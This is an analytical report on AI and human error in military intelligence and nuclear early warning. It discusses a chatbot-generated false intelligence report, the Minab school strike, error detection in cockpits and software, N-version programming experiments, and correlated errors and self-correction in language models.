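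People may also lose skill when they rely on such a system. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who began to use AI routinely in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. When they later worked without it, they found a type of growth that can become cancerous in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before they began using AI. The study only compared results before and after, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The result is still a reason to test warning crews regularly with the software switched off, particularly since an attack or a fault could disable it.

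### What nuclear warning lacks

MASAI worked as a test because screening provides many cases and outcomes eventually become known. The researchers followed more than 100,000 women for two years and learned which cancers each method had missed. They could then compare the methods and, if necessary, change the score at which a second radiologist read the images.

Nuclear warning crews see many false alarms but no real attacks, so they get only one kind of feedback. An officer who dismisses every alarm in peacetime will be right every time. He may learn to recognise particular faults, but he could become just as confident without learning to tell an attack from a malfunction. Berger and colleagues would expect feedback in this kind of setting to teach little about when to trust the machine.

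Armed forces could still measure how often the two judges' false alarms coincide. NORAD held 2,159 routine conferences in the first half of 1980. If software and an officer had judged each one separately, with the false-alarm rates used above, they would have made about one joint false alarm if their errors were independent and about 15 if r was 0.3. Six months of records could therefore be enough to detect a correlation of that size, if someone had recorded both judgements before either judge saw the other's.

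To reduce missed attacks, crews can practise on hundreds of simulated ones and learn the right answer after each, which would give them the feedback that most of the experiments lacked. But exercise designers have to guess what a real attack would look like. If they train the software on the same simulations, the crew and the software may both miss an attack that looks different.

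## Two intelligence errors in the 2026 war with Iran

Experiments can show how people respond to a machine's mistakes, but not how those mistakes spread through a military at war. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 provided two examples. A chatbot's mistake nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship, and American missiles hit a school that US target data still listed as a military site. Neither case involved a decision about nuclear weapons. Most of what is publicly known about both comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

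### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the first story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, an intelligence report had circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

The Israeli news site Ynetnews gives a full summary of CNN's account. Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, and an analyst at Special Operations Command entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent the report out. Armed personnel were preparing to board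 the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that a chatbot had helped to produce it and had misidentified the cargo, and the military called off the operation.

Four sources told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* attributes the detail about the armed boarding party to only two of them.

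Retellings also differ on who combined the open and secret material. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot did, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst supplied both. The mistake would have been easier to catch if the analyst had supplied the documents, because the analyst could have compared them with the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot retrieved them, the analyst may never have seen the passages it relied on.

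CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, only as a possibility. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify the ship's cargo or destination. Outsiders therefore cannot check one source's description of the report as "entirely false" or the claim that it "almost started a war". Boarding the ship could have caused a serious confrontation, but China would have had to choose how to respond.

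It is also unknown what prompted officials to look again. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions, and no official explanation or inquiry seems to have become public since.

### Why the report was convincing

On this account, the chatbot made the first error and the analyst passed it on. The standard format then made the claim harder to question. When analysts wrote such reports themselves, the format was at least weak evidence that someone had worked through the material. A language model can produce the same headings and tone even when no one has checked the content.

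Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, says in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. But AI, she says, makes it easier to be confident while seeing much less of the sources.

The mixture of sources could also have misled readers. A single chatbot had interpreted both the open and the secret intelligence, so one mistake could affect the whole conclusion. But if the report mentioned both, an officer might have thought they confirmed each other, as two independent sensors can.

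Keating calls the incident an apparent "textbook example" of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who acted on the chatbot's wrong answer, but it fits the officers who prepared the boarding less well. They seem to have learned that AI was involved only when they examined the report, so until then they were trusting what they took to be ordinary intelligence. Training them to be sceptical of AI would have helped little unless the report was labelled as involving AI.

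The analyst had the first chance to catch the error, by checking the chatbot's answer against the manifest. Anyone who reviewed the report before it went out had the next, and the officers planning the operation had the last. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules defines how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. The office that the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

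Someone caught the mistake before the boarding, which counts in favour of human review. But one of CNN's sources said this was not an isolated hallucination, and nobody has published figures on how many such errors reviewers catch or miss.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It draws on officials involved in an unpublished internal Pentagon inquiry.

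Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in April the local prosecutor put the toll at 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Iranian officials now say 168, and some news reports give more than 170.

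The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, and the Trump administration at first blamed Iran, but the physical evidence points to the United States. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that by early March a preliminary military inquiry had also found that US forces were likely responsible.

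The building stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database.

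That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and congressional auditors criticised the system in 2020.

*Minab School Strike*, in The Free Press Journal, cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. But images from around 2019 should have shown walls completed by 2017 and a playground visible in 2018. Either the images were older than reported, or someone looked at them and did not recognise a school. If someone missed the school, newer images alone might not have prevented the strike.

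### What is known about AI's part

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff choose targets and plan strikes. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that since late 2024 the system had also included Claude, Anthropic's language model. The evidence is stronger for some claims about Maven's role than for others.

| Claim | Public evidence |
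|---|---|
| The site's military classification was out of date | Strong: officials in the inquiry say so, and commercial images show the changes |
| Staff entered the site into Maven, and it emerged as a recommended first-day target | Officials in the inquiry, speaking anonymously |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent data | The same officials, who could not explain the expectation |
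| Maven malfunctioned | None published; Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
| Claude picked out the school | None published; The Decoder reports only that Claude, within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day |

In March, officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" rather than new technology. The later accounts of overreliance on Maven do not contradict this. People had left the wrong classification in the database, and a planner compiling a list from it by hand could have picked the same site. AI may have sped this old mistake through the planning process, and people may have missed it because they assumed the software was checking for such errors. Unlike the chatbot in the case of the ship, AI does not seem to have created the false information here.

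If the officials are right about that assumption, the staff made an omission error, because they took the absence of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong. The students in Skitka's flight simulator did the same, but their computer was supposed to announce the events they missed. Palantir says it is not responsible for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, so the staff may have relied on a check that Maven was never meant to perform.

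A former CIA director said at a conference that he believed a human had made the decision with help from AI, according to NDTV's *Will Find You* (2026). NDTV presents this as rejecting the reports of overreliance, but a person can make the final decision and still rely too heavily on the software.

### How pace reduced the checking

The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials in the inquiry said this left less time to finalise targets. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, which includes assessing how they fit an operation's aims. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes.

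Staff could use the time saved by faster preparation for verification. Reviewing 1,000 targets for an hour each would take 25 people a 40-hour week. Central Command, which ran the campaign, had no team of that size working on civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut its specialists in this field from ten to one, and cuts across several Pentagon teams came to about 90%. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and officials could not say whether one would have exposed the mistake.

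Another optional step, target vetting, tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether this included vetting. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, told reporters there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. He said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. This suggests that the shortage of people who could question a target began before Hegseth's cuts and the current version of Maven.

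Many people could therefore have stopped the strike. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019, but the note was in the wrong system. Later reviewers could have corrected the database, and Central Command could have ordered vetting or checked the site against recent images and public maps. A lawyer or launch crew further down the chain had less chance of noticing the error if they received only a target already labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

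### Changes since the strike

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. It could help with cases like Minab, but only if it has access to the relevant information. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the main target database, and a check confined to the target database would not have found the note from 2019. Some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which would at least add a separate source.

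The new function could also increase the reliance on Maven that contributed to the error. Staff expected Maven to detect stale data before it was built to do so, and they will now have more reason to expect it.

The Pentagon has not published its findings, although officials said months ago that the inquiry was almost complete. In October, the Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Draft House legislation would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian report drawing on The Atlantic, still described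 the causes of the strike as undisclosed.

The only published official finding comes from a UN fact-finding mission, which in September found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime and said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the report is not binding. The White House dismissed it. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet relaying Iranian television, reports in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) that Iran has since begun legal action in the United States and four European countries.

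Outsiders could read detailed official accounts of the 1980 false alarms and the Vincennes shootdown in the year each happened. No such account of Minab is public, so other commands and the makers of similar software have to learn from leaks.

### What carries over to nuclear warning

In both cases, unlike in a nuclear alarm, Washington chose when to act. It could have delayed the start of the war or the boarding of the ship to check its information, though at some military disadvantage. A president who hears of incoming missiles cannot postpone their arrival. A check as late as the one that stopped the boarding might come too late in a nuclear crisis.

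The ship incident is an example of the "false confidence" that Shanahan feared AI in conventional intelligence could bring into nuclear decisions. If a false report made officers think an attack was 100 times more likely that day, they would put the chance that a satellite alarm was real at about 50% instead of about 1%, using the invented figures from the earlier example of Petrov's alarm.

An actual boarding could have had a similar effect. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and after a clash at sea their warning crews would have had reason to take an ambiguous signal more seriously.

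The closest nuclear parallel to the Minab error would be outdated target data in the strike options that planners prepare in advance. A president choosing among those options within minutes would have no time to examine the data behind each target, so any outdated entry would have to be found beforehand. How carefully the nuclear forces check for outdated entries is not public.

People approved the actions in both cases, so both would have met the standard of human involvement that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit. A more useful rule would require intelligence reports to identify any claim that came from an AI system and link it to the original document. The officers preparing to board the ship could then have opened the manifest, and a targeting officer could have seen the date of the last image used for the description "Revolutionary Guard facility".

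## How people, redundant software and language models catch their own errors

Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship at the last moment, correcting somebody else's error. It would have been safer if the analyst or the chatbot had corrected it first. Correcting an error means noticing that something is wrong, diagnosing the cause and repairing it. Noticing matters most during an alarm, because an officer who can tell that a warning is false does not need to know why. NORAD's crews rejected the false warning of 3 June 1980 within minutes, although engineers were still looking for its cause three days later. Diagnosis matters more afterwards, because engineers who have not found the cause cannot be sure that they have removed it.

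### Slips, mistakes and who notices them

The psychologist James Reason separated errors in carrying out a plan, such as slips, from mistakes, which are errors in the plan itself. For example, an officer who selects the radar track next to the intended one makes a slip, while one who takes sunlight on clouds for missiles makes a mistake, even if the officer then follows the reporting procedure perfectly. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's warning that mistakes "can pass unnoticed for long periods" and that people may argue about them even after someone detects them.

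People notice a slip by comparing what they did with what they meant to do. The same comparison does not reveal a mistake, because the action matches the intention. People usually notice a mistake only when the result looks odd or when someone who does not share the wrong belief behind it points it out.

Laboratory studies broadly support this. Allwood (1984) asked 16 people to think aloud while they solved two statistics problems. They noticed 87% of their errors in carrying out a method but only 52% of their errors in choosing one. Rizzo and colleagues (1987) watched 16 people search a computer database. The participants made 1,277 errors and noticed 1,097 of them. In one version of the task, they missed 5% of their slips and 32% of their mistakes in reasoning about an unfamiliar problem. In the other version the figures were 16% and 18%, so such mistakes are not always much harder to catch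 than slips.

The way people noticed their errors varied more consistently with the type of error. They recognised 72% to 82% of slips directly, but only 15% to 29% of mistakes about unfamiliar problems. When they caught one of these mistakes, it was usually because a result looked suspicious. A warning officer who wrongly confirms an attack may not get a suspicious result in time. The clearest sign of his mistake will be that no missiles land, and the president may have already decided by then.

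In *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010), observers on 60 flights by three airlines recorded 899 departures from procedure. The crews caught only 18% of them.

| Type of deviation | Number observed | Share caught by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Operating procedures, such as flying, navigation and system settings | 314 | Over 35% |
| Use of checklists | 194 | Over 14% |
| Monitoring of the aircraft and of each other | 391 | About 6% |

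Some of these deviations were probably deliberate. On 137 occasions, a pilot omitted or delayed the callout due 1,000 feet before an assigned altitude, perhaps to deal with something more urgent. The pattern is similar to the one in the laboratory, although Berman and Dismukes did not sort the deviations into slips and mistakes. Pilots caught most wrong entries on the autopilot panel and just over half of the 62 wrong system settings, but they rarely caught poor planning for things that might go wrong. Eight times, a crew continued an unstable approach that the rules required it to abandon.

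Checking could also become a formality. In 43 cases a pilot answered a checklist item without effectively looking at it. One captain looked straight at a switch and called it "on" when it was off. Berman and Dismukes think he may have seen what he expected to see. They recommend pointing at each item while answering, as one pilot they observed did. Pointing slowed him down slightly and drew the other pilot's attention to the same switch.

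Rank also affected how often pilots caught each other's errors. Captains caught 27.9% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, but first officers caught only 12.1% of those that captains made. The observers could not tell whether first officers had failed to notice the deviations or had chosen not to speak. Pairs of students in the flight simulator also did no better than individuals, so there is more than one reason to doubt that a second crew member adds much protection. In a warning centre, the person closest to the sensor data may well be junior to the people he would have to contradict.

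People outside the cockpit catch many errors that the crew has missed. Degani and colleagues (1991) studied 371 reports of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude and found that air traffic controllers had detected 180 of the deviations. These reports exaggerate the controllers' share of all error detection, because a pilot who corrects a wrong setting at once has nothing to report. But controllers have an advantage with mistakes. A pilot who misheard an instruction will fly at the wrong altitude as he intends, while the controller knows the assigned altitude and can see on radar that the aircraft is at a different one.

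### Why a wrong diagnosis survives

Once people have settled on a diagnosis, they use it to interpret whatever happens next. Berman and Dismukes illustrate this with a scenario based on the crash of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 in August 2005. Maintenance staff had left the cabin pressure control on manual, and the pilots missed it in their checks. As the aircraft climbed, a horn sounded. The pilots knew it as the take-off warning, which they heard in tests before every flight. The horn also warns of low cabin pressure, but they probably did not remember that. Then a light came on for a failed cooling fan, which gave them a different problem to work on. Both pilots lost consciousness from lack of oxygen.

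An officer who believes an attack is under way could similarly explain away contrary evidence. If a radar shows nothing, he might conclude that the enemy has jammed it. Each explanation could be reasonable by itself, and he may not notice how many he has needed. He would be more likely to notice if he had written down at the start what he expected the radar to show, and by when.

Someone who doesn't already hold the diagnosis has a better chance of seeing the problem, provided he sees the evidence before he hears the conclusion. Better displays also help, though mostly with slips. *Intervention Strategies*, a NASA report on cockpit errors, recommends "error-evident" displays that make wrong input more obvious to the crew. Such a display can show an officer that he has selected the wrong track, but not that he has misjudged the enemy's intentions.

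### Codes, timers and votes

Engineers can make a machine detect certain errors without relying on a person's attention. An error-detecting code does this for messages. The sending computer calculates some extra digits from the message and attaches them, and the receiving computer repeats the calculation and compares its result with the attached digits.

The simplest error-detecting code adds one bit, a 0 or a 1, so that the total number of ones is even. In ASCII, a common way to encode text, the digit zero is 0110000, which contains two ones, so the extra bit is 0. If a fault turns that zero into a two, 0110010, the receiver counts three ones and rejects the message. Two wrong bits would make the number even again, so engineers use longer codes. A 16-bit check lets a randomly scrambled message through about once in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times.

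NORAD added error-detecting codes after the false alarms of June 1980, when a faulty chip had been turning zeros into twos. But such a code can detect only changes made to a message after the sender calculates the code. The test scenario that caused the false alarm of November 1979 would have passed the check, because it arrived exactly as it was sent.

A watchdog timer detects a program that has stopped working. It counts down, and the program has to reset it at regular intervals. If the program freezes, the count reaches zero and the timer restarts the computer or switches to a backup. A program that reports 200 non-existent missiles won't trigger the timer as long as it keeps resetting it on schedule.

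Majority voting compares answers. Three computers do the same calculation, and the system uses any answer that at least two of them give. If each computer fails independently with probability p, the chance that at least two fail together is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 1% this gives about 0.03%, or one failure in roughly 3,400 calculations instead of one in 100. Voting works well for parts that wear out, because they tend to fail at different times. But as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out, it does not automatically work for faults in a program's design. Three copies of a faulty program will all give the same wrong answer, so the vote won't catch the error.

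All of these methods require designers to define in advance what counts as an error, such as a mismatched code, a missed reset or a disagreement. A false report of an attack would pass them all if it were correctly formatted and on time and every source agreed on it.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

To avoid repeating a design fault in every copy of a program, separate teams can write different programs from the same specification, a method called N-version programming. It was in use by the mid-1980s. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention the Airbus A310, which used two separately written programs to control its wing flaps. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected and the pilots used backup procedures. On Swedish railways near Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two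 programs disagreed.

Nuclear warning has no equivalent of a red signal, so a person would have to decide what to do whenever the programs disagreed.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted.

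They then ran all 27 on the same million random test cases and counted a failure whenever any of 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program. They estimated that a million such unusual events could represent about 20 years of operation.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. Their published failure rates imply that, if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed together on two of them.

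The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher or textbook at one of them cannot explain the faults. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes on the same parts. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second case. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would do little to reduce such faults.

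Voting would still have made the system more reliable. On average, a single program failed 702 times in the million tests. Knight and Leveson's counts of shared failures imply that at least two programs in a randomly chosen group of three would have failed together about 37 times. Voting would therefore have reduced failures by a factor of 19, compared with more than 600 if the programs had failed independently. An engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the system's safety.

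The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. However, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Supporters of N-version programming objected, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misrepresenting the work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper claimed only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

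Testing cannot easily show how independently two very reliable programs fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. To show with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion uses, engineers would need about three billion uses without a joint failure.

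### The same test with AI programmers

Forty years later, AI has made it cheap to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI systems that write and test code. They made 69 attempts, using 23 language models in each of three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million more.

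Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Twenty-seven programs never failed. The other 21 form 210 possible pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same tests. Programs often failed on the same tests even when they were written in different languages or by different companies' AIs.

The main cause was again a geometry error. The specification required programs to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points are nearly in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them.

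Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the method is useful with AI programmers. But much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so voting improved on them much less. Each of the 27 programs that never failed would also have done better alone than the average vote. Voting is most useful when nobody knows which version is best, as will often be the case with software for detecting an attack.

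### Whether a language model can check its own work

Engineers can test a fixed program a million times, but they cannot do this with an intelligence summary written by a language model. Users may simply ask the model to check its answer instead. In an early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that models of that time generally did not improve their reasoning when asked to review it without outside feedback, and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones.

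Those results left open whether the models lacked the knowledge to correct themselves or had it and failed to use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by presenting the same error in two ways. In one condition, the error appeared in the user's message, for example a claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, Tsui inserted it into the model's own unfinished answer and let the model continue. A model that corrected the first but not the second must have had the knowledge it needed. Tsui calls the difference a blind spot:

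Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

If a model reached the right answer in 80% of cases when an error was the user's, but in only 20% when the same error was its own, its blind spot would be 75%, the relative drop in accuracy. The average blind spot across 14 openly available models was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

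Tsui traces the problem to the example answers used to train these models, which were mostly polished and rarely showed a writer making an error and then correcting it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which suggests that the models already had the ability to correct themselves but weren't using it. Additional training on 5,306 examples that contained corrections reduced the blind spot by 76% in one small model.

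Reasoning models, which write out and revise intermediate steps before they answer, mostly had small blind spots, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than a user's. Among the exceptions, one small reasoning model still had a blind spot of 49% on the simplest questions, though almost none on the hardest. But the general conclusion from 2023 no longer holds for models trained this way, and the leading systems of late 2026 are more capable than any that Tsui tested.

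The 64.5% figure is also a poor guide to how often models miss their errors in normal use, because Tsui inserted the errors. A separate test used errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these errors were presented as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to recognize the rest. If this result carried over to intelligence reports, showing a model its own report as if someone else had written it would expose only about 4% to 11% of the errors it had missed. The test used mathematics and factual questions, though, so the rate for intelligence work could be quite different.

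Review would not help when the false information comes from outside. If the target database lists a school as a military site, a model can check every step of its reasoning and still recommend the school as a target.

### Second opinions from other models

Tsui suggests passing one model's output to another, so that any error comes from outside the model checking it. This would help with the blind spot, but only if the second model has not learned the same falsehood.

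Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models and different questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company were more likely to agree when wrong, as were more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. Buying the best model from each of two suppliers may therefore provide less diversity than it seems to.

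The comparison with random choice somewhat overstates the problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two strangers would probably also choose the same one more than a third of the time. But a warning centre would face the same difficulty with ambiguous evidence, whatever the reason for the agreement.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to mark the work of other models. The marking models overrated less accurate ones because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. A model asked to review an intelligence report could accept errors in it for the same reason.

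Forecasts seem to be even more closely correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports how three models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, answered 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, while the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The practical difference is large. If n equally good forecasters have errors with correlation r, the variance of their average error, compared with that of one forecaster, is:

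[1 + (n − 1)r] ÷ n

Consulting three models with r = 0.77 instead of one reduces the variance by only 15%, while consulting three people with r = 0.2 reduces it by 53%. The human correlation comes from earlier research, not from the questions the models answered, so the true gap may be different. Unexpected events also push everyone's errors in the same direction, which raises the correlation even if the models share no flaw.

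A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority did not always choose the same answer. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

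Given these results, it is unwise to assume that the correlation r in the earlier formula is low just because the two judges are different models. A warning centre could measure r by testing the models on its past false alarms. For intelligence reports, checking a model's claim against the original document would be better than asking a second model whether the claim sounds right.

### Speed, scope and spread

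People, conventional software and language models differ in how quickly they correct errors, which errors they can correct, and how many others benefit from the correction.

| | During an alarm | Afterwards | Spread of the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Can reconsider within minutes, including for reasons that nobody foresaw | Can learn from the case if someone establishes what happened | May stay with that person unless colleagues, training or procedures pass it on |
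| Conventional software | Can detect a defined fault in a fraction of a second, but cannot add a new check by itself | Engineers have to find the fault and change the program | Reaches every copy that receives the update |
| Language model | Can revise an answer in seconds, but may repeat the error or introduce a new one | Developers can retrain it, change its instructions or connect it to better sources | Reaches every user of the new version |

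Petrov's case shows that people can catch errors that nobody programmed a system to check for. He recognised within minutes that a five-missile attack made no sense. But his insight protected only his own shift, and would have helped other officers only if the Soviet military had taught it to them. The later changes to the satellites' hardware and software helped officers on every shift.

Language models can be corrected partly as people are and partly as software is. A user can point out an error and get a better answer at once, but the correction usually ends with the conversation unless the system stores it. Another officer who asks the same question later may get the original error. A lasting repair has to come from the developer or whoever runs the system, and it may change answers to other questions, so the new version needs testing too.

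An unrepaired fault is also present in every copy. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which each firm used a language model to choose the top quarter of applicants for interview. Even when 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants independently and at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of those rejections may have been correct, because some applicants may have been unsuitable for every firm. But an applicant whom the models wrongly undervalued could not rely on another firm to correct the error. Allied warning centres that used the same model could all misread the same signal, and each might take the others' agreement as confirmation.

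A faulty update would spread in the same way. Armed forces could reduce that risk by installing a new version at one command post first and comparing its results with those of the old version elsewhere. But two posts might then show different pictures of the same event, a problem GAO reported at NORAD in 1985. Crews would need to know which version each post was running, or they could lose time during an alarm trying to explain a difference that the update had caused.

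## Whether human and machine errors can be put on one scale

Researchers can compare an officer with a warning program by giving both the same recorded tracks and marking their answers. Each then has a false-alarm rate and a miss rate. Combining the two rates into one figure also requires the share of reports that are real attacks and the harm that each kind of error does:

Expected harm per report = (share real × miss rate × harm of a miss) + (share false × false-alarm rate × harm of a false alarm)

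Suppose, with invented figures, that the software raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless tracks and misses 2% of attacks, while the officer raises a false alarm on 0.2% and misses 10%. If one track in 1,000 is a real attack, the officer does less harm unless a missed attack is more than about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in ten is real, the software does less harm even when the two errors are equally bad. Which of them does less harm can therefore depend on how common real attacks are, even if their error rates stay the same.

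The two judges may also differ mainly in how much evidence they demand before reporting an attack. Signal detection theory separates this threshold from the ability to tell attacks from harmless events, which it measures as d′:

d′ = z(share of attacks detected) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. The software scores 4.4 and the officer 4.2, so they are almost equally good at telling the two apart. A commander who wanted the officer to have a lower miss rate could tell him to report on weaker evidence, but would have to accept more false alarms.

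How harmful a missed warning or a false alarm is depends on the country's forces and on who is judging. Herbert Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that a state without missiles in vulnerable silos has less reason to launch on warning. A missed or late warning would therefore do it less harm. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports on a workshop at the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, where participants thought that leaders in a crisis would worry more about failing to act on a real threat than about reacting to a false one.

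### How reactor engineers score human error

Nuclear power engineers already include human and machine failures in one calculation. To estimate the chance of a reactor accident, they combine the probability that a pump fails or a valve sticks with the probability that an operator makes a mistake. They use human reliability analysis to estimate the operator's probability of error.

SPAR-H, a widely used method for estimating human error, comes from 2005 work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civil reactors. It starts with an error probability of 1% for diagnosing a problem and 0.1% for carrying out an action. The analyst then multiplies the relevant probability by factors for eight conditions, including stress, available time, training and the quality of the displays. The table shows how stress and available time change the error probability for a diagnosis.

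| Condition | Multiplier | Probability of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1% |
| High stress | 2 | 2% |
| Extreme stress | 5 | 5% |
| About two-thirds of the time normally needed | 10 | 10% |
| Extreme stress and two-thirds of the time | 50 | 50% |
| Too little time to diagnose at all | none | 100% |

With three or more adverse conditions, plain multiplication can give a probability above 100%, so SPAR-H uses a correction. If p is the starting probability and M the product of the multipliers, the result is:

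pM ÷ [p(M − 1) + 1]

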